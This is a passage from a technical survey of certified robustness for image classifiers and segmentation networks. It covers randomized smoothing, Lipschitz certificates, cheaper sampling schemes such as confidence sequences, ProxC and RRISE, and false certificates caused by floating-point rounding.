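Many abstentions occur where two objects meet. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels in Cityscapes but on 5.1% of the others. They also found that unstable pixels often fluctuate between related classes, such as car and truck. Their method certifies such a pixel as "vehicle" instead of abstaining.

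The method uses the first small set of noisy copies to measure the gap between the average scores of each pixel's top two classes. The smaller the gap, the broader the group of classes it assigns to the pixel. If the group is "vehicle", votes for car, truck and bus in the second set of copies all count as votes for "vehicle". The rest of the procedure is the same as in SegCertify. Choosing the group from separate copies keeps the tests valid, so the joint guarantee still holds with probability at least 1 − α.

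If the image is altered, the method may choose a different group for the same pixel. But within the certified radius, "vehicle" keeps more than half of the probability, so the method cannot label the pixel as a building unless a sampling error occurs.

On Cityscapes, abstentions on boundary pixels fell from 19.3% to 13.7%. On COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171 classes, abstentions on all pixels fell from 21.7% to 14.2%. Anani and colleagues give a broad label only partial credit because it is less informative. With 19 classes, a correct label for a single class scores 1, and a correct label for a group of four scores 0.53. The average score rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff-10K. The score depends only on the number of classes in a group, not on how much the distinction between them matters. For example, a driving system may be able to brake for a "vehicle"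 without knowing which kind it is.

### One perturbation against every pixel

SegCertify checks each pixel against the perturbation that would be worst for that pixel. An attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole image, so even if every pixel is vulnerable, it may be impossible to change all their labels at once. A collective certificate takes this into account and gives a lower bound on the number of pixels that keep their labels.

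Ordinary smoothing radii do not contain enough information for a collective certificate. They give only a length for each pixel, so a perturbation longer than several of the radii might change all of those pixels together. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* addresses this by using different noise for different parts of the image. It divides the image into a grid and, when labeling the pixels of one cell, adds little noise nearby and more noise far away. If σᵢ is the noise level at input value i and p is the probability of the pixel's label, the label is stable as long as

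Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

Suppose pixel A lies in the left half of an image and pixel B in the right half. Each has a label probability of 0.977 under noise with σ = 0.25 in its own half and σ = 1 in the other. Either certificate can fail under a perturbation of length 0.5 in the pixel's own half, but a single perturbation must have a length of at least 0.69 to make both fail. If the attacker is limited to a length of 0.6, separate certificates guarantee neither pixel, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least one keeps its label, without showing which. For a whole image, an optimization program finds the division of the attacker's budget that leaves the fewest guaranteed pixels.

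In one experiment, combining the certificates this way extended the largest certifiable radius from 0.45 to 1.15. However, the method needs a separate set of noisy copies for each grid cell. With 15 cells and 10,240 copies per cell, it processes 153,600 copies. With the same total, SegCertify gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness for most networks.

The results on Cityscapes were worse. Localized smoothing did better than SegCertify only for networks that segmented the images very poorly. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that the DeepLabv3 network uses information from a wide area, so attacks on different pixels compete less for the same budget. Processing 153,600 copies of each image with DeepLabv3 took 1,204 seconds, while the optimization took under three seconds.

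### A Lipschitz bound for the whole image

Deterministic verifiers based on bound propagation or exact search have so far handled only small segmentation networks. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) instead built a version of DeepLabV3 with a limited Lipschitz constant. A single run of this network gives both the labels and the information needed for a collective certificate.

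If an attacker moves the image by at most ε, the network's scores for all pixels and classes, taken together as one vector, move by at most Lε. Changing a pixel's label requires a certain movement in that pixel's own scores, and the movements for all changed pixels count toward this one limit. If rᵢ is the ordinary Lipschitz radius of pixel i, an attacker can change a set of pixels only if the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε². The program sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squares until the sum reaches ε², which gives the largest number of labels that could change. For example, if every pixel has a radius of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, at most 100 labels can change, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.1². Certifying each pixel separately at ε = 0.1 would not guarantee any of the labels.

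The calculation may overestimate the damage, because there may be no image within the permitted distance that produces the worst combination of scores. On 500 images, Massena and colleagues found that the gap between guaranteed accuracy and accuracy under real attacks seemed to grow with ε.

### Both certificates on the same network

Massena and colleagues then compared this certificate with SegCertify at radius 0.1, using a single Lipschitz network that segmented 128-by-128-pixel photographs of cats and dogs. They ran SegCertify with α = 0.01 and chose the best of seven noise levels for each number of noisy copies. They measured the share of pixels guaranteed to be correct and counted abstentions as errors.

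SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to guarantee a higher accuracy than the Lipschitz bound. At equal guaranteed accuracy, SegCertify took about 2,000 times as long per image as the Lipschitz bound.

Part of the reason is that a small number of copies forces SegCertify to use more noise, which makes the image harder for the network to segment. At radius 0.1, σ = 0.1 requires a threshold of τ = 0.841, while σ = 0.05 requires τ = 0.977. With 16,384 pixels, even a unanimous vote needs at least 83 copies to pass at σ = 0.1 and 622 at σ = 0.05.

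The experiment was meant to show whether smoothing does better with many noisy copies because its certificates are tighter or because ordinary networks are more accurate. Using the same weights for both methods removes the difference in networks, but the Lipschitz bound applies to the network f, while SegCertify certifies its smoothed version g. When SegCertify guarantees more pixels, the Lipschitz bound on f may be loose, or g may be more robust than f.

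SegCertify identifies particular pixels that, with probability at least 0.99, all keep their smoothed labels. The Lipschitz figure has no failure probability, but it only counts the pixels that keep their labels, and these can differ from one attack to another. Requiring the Lipschitz bound to identify pixels that keep their labels under every attack would lower its score, perhaps by a lot.

The choice of network favors the Lipschitz bound. Massena and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of every layer and trained the network for large margins. The training steps they list include cropping, flipping and rotating images, but not adding the noise that smoothing normally needs. The result is therefore good evidence for trying the Lipschitz bound first on an existing network of this kind, but weak evidence about which method to choose before training one.

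### Different networks on street scenes

Massena and colleagues addressed that choice in a second comparison, which gave each method a network suited to it. They ran SegCertify on an ordinary DeepLabV3 trained with noise, and compared it with their Lipschitz version on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. α was 0.001.

| Radius | Method | Runs of the network | Guaranteed pixel accuracy | Time per image |
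|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

Smoothing overtook the Lipschitz bound with 80 runs at the smaller radius and was well ahead with 120 at the larger one. The jump from 38.9% to 84.8% is probably due mostly to the lower noise level. For a million pixels at radius 0.17, a unanimous vote is enough only with at least 95 runs when σ = 0.2 and at least 62 when σ = 0.3, so 60 runs could not have certified any pixel at either noise level.

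Massena and colleagues conclude that smoothing takes about 600 times as long to match their network. But doubling the runs from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so running the network accounts for a small part of the total. Much of the rest probably goes to computing p-values, which took about 30 seconds per image in Fischer and colleagues' experiments. A program could avoid this by calculating the p-value of each possible count once and looking it up for every pixel, since 120 runs allow only 121 counts. Judging by these timings, that would probably bring the factor below 100. The factor of 2,000 should change less, because it comes from images with one sixty-fourth as many pixels and from many more runs.

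The Lipschitz constraint also lowers accuracy. When trained for accuracy alone, the Lipschitz network labeled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for an unconstrained network of the same design. That version was too fragile to give useful certificates, so the certified network had to be less accurate still. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for Lipschitz networks to match the best smoothed networks when there is time for many noisy copies. SegCertify is too slow for a system that must respond in a fraction of a second, even without the time needed for the p-values.

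Pixel accuracy can also be high even when a model fails on small objects. Massena and colleagues calculated a separate guarantee for people in Cityscapes, using the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area. Without an attack, this ratio was 47.4%. At radius 0.1, the guaranteed ratio was only 3.8%, because an attacker could direct the whole budget at the few pixels that show people.

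## Certificates from fewer noisy samples

CERTIFY takes almost two minutes per ImageNet photograph because it runs the network 100,100 times. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the number of runs. Some keep the original pointwise guarantee, others replace it with a guarantee about averages, and a few give only an estimate.

### Stopping early and choosing seeds

The simplest shortcut, recomputing the Clopper-Pearson bound as the votes come in and stopping as soon as it is high enough, breaks the guarantee. The bound is valid for a number of copies fixed in advance, and every extra check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a certificate. In the earlier example of an input on a linear classifier's boundary, a single check after 100,000 copies issues a false certificate in at most one of 1,000 runs. Checking after every copy from the 100th to the 100,000th, and stopping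 at the first success, issues one in about 3% of runs. With no limit on the number of copies, this procedure would eventually issue one in every run.

Choosing among random seeds has the same effect, because the seed determines the noise. Fixing one seed in advance is harmless and makes the result reproducible. But if someone tries 100 seeds on the boundary input and keeps the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate rises from 0.001 to as much as 0.095. A reader who sees only the chosen seed cannot tell that others were tried. To keep the overall chance at 0.001, each of the 100 runs would need an α of 0.00001.

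A program can safely stop early and abstain as soon as the votes make a certificate look very unlikely, because this can only remove certificates that the full procedure would have issued. It can also use a small first sample to decide how many noisy copies to draw, provided that it computes the bound from new copies.

*RRISE* includes a comparison method that does not follow these rules. The method draws up to 10,000 copies in ten batches and stops when further copies seem unlikely to increase the radius much. It then computes an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound from the copies drawn. Because the votes influence when it stops, the stated failure probability does not hold.

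### A bound that holds at every sample size

Voráček provides a valid way to stop early, called a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, computed as the sample grows, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. The user can therefore stop at any point and for any reason. A user who still has no certificate after 100,000 copies can also keep drawing, which CERTIFY does not allow.

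The simpler of Voráček's two constructions computes a new bound each time the number of copies doubles. It assigns the bound at 2ᵏ copies a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), the same sequence as in the earlier scheme for a stream of images. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling continues, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

Dividing α among repeated tests weakens the certificates modestly. At 1,024 copies, k is 10 and the bound uses α/110. With α = 0.001, a class then needs about 581 votes for a certificate of any size, compared with 562 in a single test planned for 1,024 copies. At 65,536 copies, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 3.55σ instead of 3.71σ.

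Checking only at each doubling keeps the price low. If the program computed a bound after every copy and gave the t-th one α/(t(t + 1)), the allowance at 65,536 copies would be about 2 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁶ under the doubling schedule. Waiting costs little, because the most recent bound stays valid and always uses more than half of the copies drawn so far. With this schedule, the width of the confidence interval after t copies is at most proportional to

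√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t).

A test with a fixed sample size has the same formula without the log log t term, which grows extremely slowly. Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can improve on the rate with this term by more than a constant factor.

The second construction is based on a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes all their money on each vote, part on the guessed class and part against it. To test whether the class could have probability p, the game pays 1/p times the stake on the class if the vote is for it, and 1/(1 − p) times the stake against it otherwise. If p is the true probability, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. So when α = 0.001 and the gambler reaches 1,000 dollars, the program rules out p.

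The gambler divides the money in proportion to the votes so far, after adding half a vote to each side. Since this division does not depend on p, one series of bets tests every value of p. In the earlier coin example, ten heads in ten tosses were just enough to conclude that the coin favors heads. Betting requires 13 heads in a row, and the doubling schedule requires 16 because it has no check between 8 and 16 tosses.

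Voráček tested both constructions on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, deciding for each image whether p_A is high enough to certify one chosen radius. The program answers yes when its lower bound on p_A passes the required value and no when its upper bound falls below it. After a no, g may still be robust at that radius, but this p_A cannot support the certificate. For these experiments, Voráček replaced the doubling schedule with one that checks whenever the sample has grown by 10%. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, checks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies and gives each check a quarter of α. The table shows the average number of copies per image for two training runs of the same kind of network.

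| Radius | Training run | Four checks | Check at every 10% growth | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 0.5 | Second | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | First | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 1.25 | Second | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | First | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 2.0 | Second | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting needed 25 to 188 times fewer noisy copies than the usual 100,000. The reduction varies so much because images with a p_A close to the required value use most of the copies. Halving the distance to that value roughly quadruples the number of copies needed.

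The savings disappear if the user wants a precise estimate of p_A instead of a yes or no. Narrowing the interval for p_A to a width of 0.01, with 99.9% confidence, took almost 200,000 copies on average.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a separate test of the betting method on networks trained with noise. On ImageNet, betting reduced the time per image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, and certified accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of standard smoothing's at every radius tested.

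### A randomized confidence bound

Voráček also describes a randomized version of the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a count of x successes, it draws a number w between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and finds the p at which

P(more than x successes) + w · P(exactly x successes) = α.

With w = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and any smaller w gives a higher one.

In the earlier example of two coin tosses with α = 0.05, the ordinary bound after two heads is √0.05, or 0.224, so it is never too high for a fair coin. The randomized bound after two heads is √(0.05/w), which reaches 0.5 when w is 0.2 or less. A fair coin gives two heads with probability 0.25, and w is at most 0.2 with probability 0.2. The bound therefore reaches the true value with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is the full error rate that α permits. The same is true for every other value of p.

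No valid lower bound with the same α is tighter than the randomized bound, in the sense that none is more likely to rule out any value below the true probability, whatever that probability is. Ruling out a value q amounts to rejecting q in a statistical test. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test most likely to reject a q below the true probability rejects it when the count is high, with a random decision at the borderline count so that the error rate is exactly α. The randomized bound applies this test to every q.

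The gain is largest when nearly all copies agree, which softens the sharp drop at the end of certified-accuracy graphs. If 100 copies all agree and w is 0.5, the radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. With 100,000 copies, it rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

One odd consequence of exact error rates is that a unanimous vote with w at most α gives a bound of 1 and an infinite radius. With α = 0.001, this happens in one of every 1,000 unanimous votes. The guarantee already accounts for these cases, and a program can cap the radius without affecting α. But the program must draw w only once, because redrawing until w is small would be another form of seed selection.

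The randomized bound and the confidence sequences both keep the pointwise guarantee.

### ProxC and the average image

ProxC, from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), saves more computation but has only a marginal guarantee. Preparing and using its approval test at a fixed radius r takes four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled calibration images and run the full smoothing certificate on each at radius r.
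2. Draw one noisy copy of each image and record the score that f gives to the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest score threshold at which only a few of the uncertified images pass.
4. For a new image, choose the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies, then draw one more copy and approve the prediction if f's score for that class is above the threshold.

The calibration has to allow for an attacker who alters the new image to raise the chance that its noisy copy passes. The smoothing theorem limits this increase. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, an attacker can raise a 2.7% chance to at most 5%, so ProxC calibrates to 2.7% to guarantee a false approval rate of 5%. With 500 calibration images, this allows at most 12 uncertified ones to pass.

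The paper compares the results on ImageNet at this radius. The certified ratio is the share of images that receive a certificate or approval, whether or not the predicted class is correct. Certified accuracy counts only those images whose predicted class is also correct.

| Method | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy | Runs of the network per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 | Pointwise, with a failure probability |
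| ProxC | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 | Marginal |
| Deterministic network | Not given | 35.0% | 1 | Pointwise, with no failure probability |

The deterministic network's 35.0% is a certified accuracy, so it should be compared with ProxC's 48.53%, not its 56.11%. The networks also have different architectures, and a newer deterministic network in the same paper reaches 41.2%. ProxC's certified accuracy is higher than that of both deterministic networks, but its guarantee is weaker.

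ProxC approved 56.11% of the unaltered images. Its observed error, the share of all images that it approved although smoothing had not certified them, was 2.29%, close to the calibrated limit. About one approval in 25 therefore lacked a certificate, though some of those predictions may still be robust.

A user can also run the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image. This raises the certified ratio to 72.35% and takes an average of 829 runs per image. The extra 2.29 points above ordinary smoothing come from images that ProxC approves but smoothing would not have certified, so the combined method still has only a marginal guarantee.

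The method works best at small radii. At radius 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of the images, while smoothing certified 55%. At 0.75, the calibrated limit falls to about 0.08%, and no threshold can meet it with fewer than about 1,200 calibration images. The experiments used 200 to 500, so ProxC approved no images.

### What a marginal guarantee requires

ProxC's guarantee, unlike CERTIFY's, assumes that the calibration images and the new image, before any attack, are exchangeable. This means that reordering them would not change their joint probability, as when they are all drawn at random from the same collection. The assumption fails if the calibration images come from one camera and the new images from another, or if f was trained on the calibration images but not on the new ones. It also fails if an attacker can choose which images to submit, even without altering them.

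Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee does not apply to each subgroup separately. Suppose 5% of a system's images show night scenes, and an attacker can get ProxC to approve a changed prediction on every one of them. If there are no false approvals in daylight, the overall false-approval rate is the promised 5%, even though the test gives no protection at night.

In tests on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, the calibrated limit was 1.60% and the average error was 1.58%. Error ranged from 0.74% for dogs to 2.63% for trucks, and four of the ten classes exceeded the limit. Given that error rate for trucks before an attack, the smoothing theorem's upper bound on their false approval rate under attack is about 7.5%, instead of 5%. The share of approvals that lacked a certificate ranged from 3.1% for horses to 10.4% for cats.

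Separate thresholds for each predicted class could correct this, but each class would need its own calibration images, at least 244 at radius 0.5. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that is at least 244,000 fully certified images.

The error also depends on which images are used for calibration. The CIFAR-10 tests repeated the calibration with 500 different random sets. With 500 images per set, the error at radius 0.25 averaged 1.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points. Many sets therefore gave an error above the 1.60% limit, and a user who calibrates once cannot tell whether their set is one of them.

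### Radii predicted by a second network

Another way to avoid sampling is to train a second network to predict the votes. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, recorded the share of votes for each class, and trained a surrogate network to predict these shares from the image alone. To certify a new image, the method multiplies the predicted shares by 100,000 and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound as if the results were real counts. It also uses a small real sample to check that the surrogate has picked the right class. This reduced the certification time per image from 11.5 seconds to about 0.02 seconds.

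The Clopper-Pearson bound has no statistical meaning here because it allows for chance variation in a count, and the predicted count has none. The predicted count's error comes from the surrogate, and the formula does not account for the size of that error.

The errors were large. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the predicted radius exceeded the sampled one for 18.7% to 22.9% of the test images, depending on σ and the surrogate. With the smallest surrogate at σ = 0.5, the excess averaged 0.205, on sampled radii that averaged 0.762. Sampling error makes the sampled radii slightly too small, but only by about 0.01 at these settings, so it explains little of the excess. Some of the predicted radii may still hold for g, but the method doesn't show which ones.

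A graph of certified accuracy hardly shows the problem, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. At radius 0.75, the same surrogate gave a certified accuracy of 33.0%, and real sampling gave 32.4%. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates need stronger mathematical support.

*RRISE*, from June 2026, adds part of that support. It also trains a surrogate on recorded votes, but measures the surrogate's errors on a separate set of M calibration images. For each image, it subtracts a sampled Clopper-Pearson lower bound from the surrogate's predicted top-class probability. It sorts these differences and uses the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as a margin. For a new image, the program subtracts this margin from the predicted probability and computes the radius from the result. If the Clopper-Pearson bounds fail with probability β, the reduced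 probability exceeds the true p_A with probability at most β + γ.

This guarantee is marginal and depends on exchangeability, as ProxC's does. The main experiments set β + γ to 0.25, 250 times the usual α of 0.001. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, RRISE certified the correct class for 27.4% of the images, but its guarantee allows an overestimated probability on up to 25% of all images.

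The paper also uses an α of 0.25 for standard smoothing, which certified 28.0%. The two guarantees still differ at the same α. With 10,000 copies and a p_A of 0.9, a Clopper-Pearson bound that is too high is usually off by only a few thousandths. RRISE's guarantee limits how often overestimates occur but not how large they are.

A much stricter level would probably make the certificates far less useful. With 999 calibration images and γ = 0.001, for example, the safety margin would equal the largest difference in the calibration set.

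An attack before certification is a more serious problem. Suppose RRISE correctly certifies a photograph, and an attacker then submits a slightly altered version from inside the certified ball. The smoothed classifier g still returns the same class, but RRISE takes its predictions from the surrogate, an ordinary network that the altered image may fool. If the surrogate assigns a high probability to the wrong class, RRISE would certify that class. RRISE's calibration does not cover this case because an altered image is not exchangeable with the calibration images. ProxC's calibration allows for such changes. To benefit from RRISE's certificates under attack, a system would have to take its predictions from g, for example by running PREDICT on each incoming image.

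RRISE also requires a lot of computation up front. Recording 10,000 votes for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 500 million runs of the network. It therefore saves computation compared with standard smoothing only after about 50,000 new images, and compared with methods that vary the sample size only after roughly 200,000.

### Approximations in the Laplace-bridged method

The Laplace-bridged method, which samples from an approximation instead of running the network on noisy copies, makes these simplifications:

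1. It treats the network up to its last layer as linear near the image x. The noise then changes the values entering the last layer in direct proportion to its size.
2. It treats the weights of the last layer as random, with a bell-shaped distribution around their trained values, and assumes that the resulting class scores also follow a bell-shaped distribution.
3. It converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion ignores correlations between the scores of different classes.

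The program then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often the leading class has the largest value. The Clopper-Pearson bound on this count does not account for error in the approximations.

The paper proves a bound on the error of the third approximation when the scores vary little. The bound includes a constant whose value the paper does not give, and the program does not lower p_A to allow for this error. The theorem does not cover the first two approximations, and the second changes the classifier, since the real f has fixed weights.

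The linear approximation is probably the most damaging. Under a linear model, noise pushes the scores up as much as down, so the average scores equal the scores for the original photograph. The method therefore tends to predict the class that f gives without noise, even though that prediction has almost no influence on the real smoothed classifier.

The paper's own results suggest how large the error is. The table shows certified accuracy with σ = 0.5 for networks trained without noise.

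| Dataset | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sampling | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace-bridged | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Sampling | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Laplace-bridged | 67.0% | 62.5% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The paper presents these differences as stronger robustness. But a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.841, and sampling with 100,000 noisy copies would almost always detect a value clearly above that. On CIFAR-10, sampling found the correct class at that level for only 0.8% of the images. If both methods used the same network, as the paper's description suggests, the Laplace-bridged lower bound on p_A is false for about 80% of the images, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%.

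The certificates cannot be read as applying to the approximation, either. The smoothing theorem relates the predictions of one base classifier under noise centered at two points. The Laplace-bridged method builds a new linear model at each input, so the theorem does not connect its predictions for x and a nearby image. The same problem arises when a program chooses a different σ for every image.

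## False certificates caused by floating-point arithmetic

The failure probability α accounts only for unlucky draws of noise. The guarantee also assumes that the computer adds the noise to the image exactly. But computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each calculation. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs classifiers for which this rounding makes CERTIFY issue a false certificate on practically every run, even with α = 0.001.

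### Values that noise cannot reach

A computer that worked in decimal and kept three significant digits could store 0.0134 and 0.0135, which are 0.0001 apart. Near 0.8, the closest numbers it could store would be 0.001 apart.

Suppose a pixel value is 0.824. Adding noise of −0.811 gives 0.013, and the next noise value the computer can store, −0.810, gives 0.014, so no noise value gives 0.0134. But if the original pixel value is 0, noise of 0.0134 gives exactly that result. Anyone who sees 0.0134 can therefore rule out 0.824 as the original value.

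A short calculation detects such cases. Subtracting 0.824 from 0.0134 gives −0.8106, which the computer rounds to −0.811. Adding 0.824 back gives 0.013 instead of 0.0134. If the noisy value is 0.013, the same two steps return it unchanged. With exact arithmetic, they would return every number unchanged.

### A false radius of 1.26

Voráček and Hein turned this calculation into a base classifier that takes a single number as input. The classifier subtracts 210/255 (about 0.824) from the input and then adds it back. It returns class 1 if the result equals the input and class 0 otherwise.

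They set σ = 0.5 and ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the input 210/255. It assigned class 1 to practically every copy. A simple confidence bound, looser than Clopper-Pearson, gave a top-class probability of at least 0.994 and a certified radius of 1.26. The point 0 is about 0.82 away, so the certificate implies that the smoothed classifier returns class 1 there too. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 received class 1, so the smoothed classifier actually predicts class 0 there.

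Chance cannot explain this result. If the probability of class 1 is at least 99.4% at 210/255, then by the smoothing theorem it must be at least 81% at 0. The estimate of 46% is far below that, and with 100,000 copies its standard error is only about 0.16 percentage points.

More samples make the problem worse. With the Clopper-Pearson bound, the false radius is about 1.9 for 100,000 copies and 2.17 for a million. Lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million still leaves a radius of 1.82, and bringing it below 0.82 with 100,000 copies would require an α of about 10⁻²²⁰⁰. The estimate of the top-class probability at 210/255 is correct, but the error comes from converting that probability to a radius, which the theorem justifies only for exact noise.

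In exact arithmetic, this base classifier would return class 1 for every input and the certificate would be true, but the certificate is false for the function that the computer runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### A perfect score on CIFAR-10

The effect is much stronger for images, because a classifier can apply the test to all 3,072 numbers and return class 1 only if every one passes. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for each CIFAR-10 test image. They raised 512 of the image's numbers by 1/255, the smallest possible step, which moves the image by less than 0.09. The probability of class 1 fell from almost 1 to at most 0.2.

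They also constructed a single classifier for 1,000 test images, after merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, smoothing gives it a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3. Yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. If the certificates were true, the correct class would still have a probability of at least 0.977 at that distance.

Voráček and Hein designed this counterexample around the same images they used to test it, so it is not evidence that networks trained in the ordinary way receive false certificates. But the smoothing theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier, and the example shows that its guarantee can fail in the usual implementation.

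### Assumptions that α leaves out

The theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ. Voráček and Hein measured how much rounding reduces this overlap. With σ = 1, they could change most pixel values by at most 2/255 so that at least 1% of the noisy copies of the old value could not have come from the new one. If half of the pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image change this way, a noisy copy of the old image has at most a 0.99¹⁵³⁶ chance (about 2 in 10 million) of also being a possible copy of the new one. The two images are only about 0.31 apart, so with exact Gaussian noise the distributions would overlap by about 88%.

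This matters only if the network's output depends on the last few digits of its input. In ordinary networks it probably depends on them very little, but the theorem has to hold for every network.

The proof also assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian. Standard programs produce Gaussian noise by transforming uniformly distributed random numbers, and each step introduces rounding errors. Voráček and Hein found no false certificate caused by these errors, and their one-dimensional example does not depend on them. They still wanted to remove the errors because Ilya Mironov had used similar ones in 2012 to break differential privacy guarantees.

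Any implementation also needs a base classifier whose outputs do not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein describe a program that returns one class for its first million calls and another class after that. CERTIFY makes only 100,100 calls, so it would find a unanimous vote and return the largest possible radius. Predictions for the same image after the first million calls would give the other class. A developer could break this requirement by accident, for example with a layer whose output depends on the other images in the same batch.

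Finally, α applies to truly random noise, but computers normally use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed calculation. Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical test can distinguish from random numbers.

### A repair for ordinary images

One possible repair is to treat the rounding error as a tiny adversarial perturbation and prove that it cannot change f's prediction on any noisy copy of the input. Voráček and Hein rejected this because the Lipschitz bounds of the deep networks used for smoothing, between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, are far too large for such a proof.

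Their own repair removes the rounding errors by working with the whole brightness levels, 0 to 255, of standard image files. Suppose the base classifier first rounds each noisy value to the nearest whole level. The program then never needs the unrounded noise and can draw the rounded change directly:

1. Calculate the probability of every whole-number change with high-precision arithmetic. With σ = 0.5, for example, the noise rounds to zero with a probability of about 0.0031.
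2. Divide the integers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 among the possible changes in proportion to these probabilities.
3. For each number in the image, draw one of these integers at random, look up the change and add it to the brightness level.
4. Run the network on the result, then count the votes and compute the radius as usual.

The additions in step 3 involve only whole numbers, so the computer performs them exactly. The result has the same distribution as if exact Gaussian noise had been added to the image and the sum then rounded. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that first rounds its input, so the usual formula gives a valid radius.

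A few of the integers lie on the border between two changes. If the program draws one, it counts that noisy copy as a vote against the class it is certifying. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph, the probability of drawing even one is less than 4 in a million. The repair assumes only a source of fair coin tosses and, as before, outputs that do not depend on earlier calls.

The network still rounds its calculations, but this does not invalidate the certificate, because the base classifier f in the theorem is the network with its rounding included. The certificate does assume that later predictions use the same f. If a different graphics processor rounds differently, f changes slightly, and the smoothed classifier g might change too.

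Calculating the probabilities takes four to six minutes, once for each noise level. The table shows the time per image after that.

| Dataset | Noisy copies | Standard smoothing | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

The repair adds almost no computing time only if all images use the same noise samples. Sharing the samples rules out Cohen and colleagues' bound for a whole test set, and it is unsafe if attackers can see earlier results. Voráček and Hein regard the extra time needed without sharing as a matter of implementation, so a faster program for drawing the noise might remove much of it.

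The repaired method barely changed the certificates for ordinary networks. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, both methods gave a certified accuracy of 50.2% at radius 0.5 and 33.8% at radius 1.0. Across the CIFAR-10 networks tested, no figure differed by more than one percentage point, and the repaired method scored slightly higher about as often as slightly lower. Users can therefore switch to the repaired method without losing accuracy, although this agreement does not prove that the old certificates were true. In the one-dimensional example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the point 0.

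If an input's values are not whole levels, the user can round it to a fine grid, certify the rounded version and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. For a CIFAR-10-sized image and a grid spacing of 1/1000, this reduces the radius by at most about 0.03.

### False proofs from deterministic verifiers

Deterministic verification has the same weakness, even for a linear classifier, whose exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A computer may round this radius up, so the certificate wrongly covers a thin layer of inputs. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched this layer and found adversarial examples in more than half of their attempts on random linear classifiers. They measured the length of each perturbation with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round it down. When they used an upper bound on the length instead, fewer attacks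 succeeded, but some still did.

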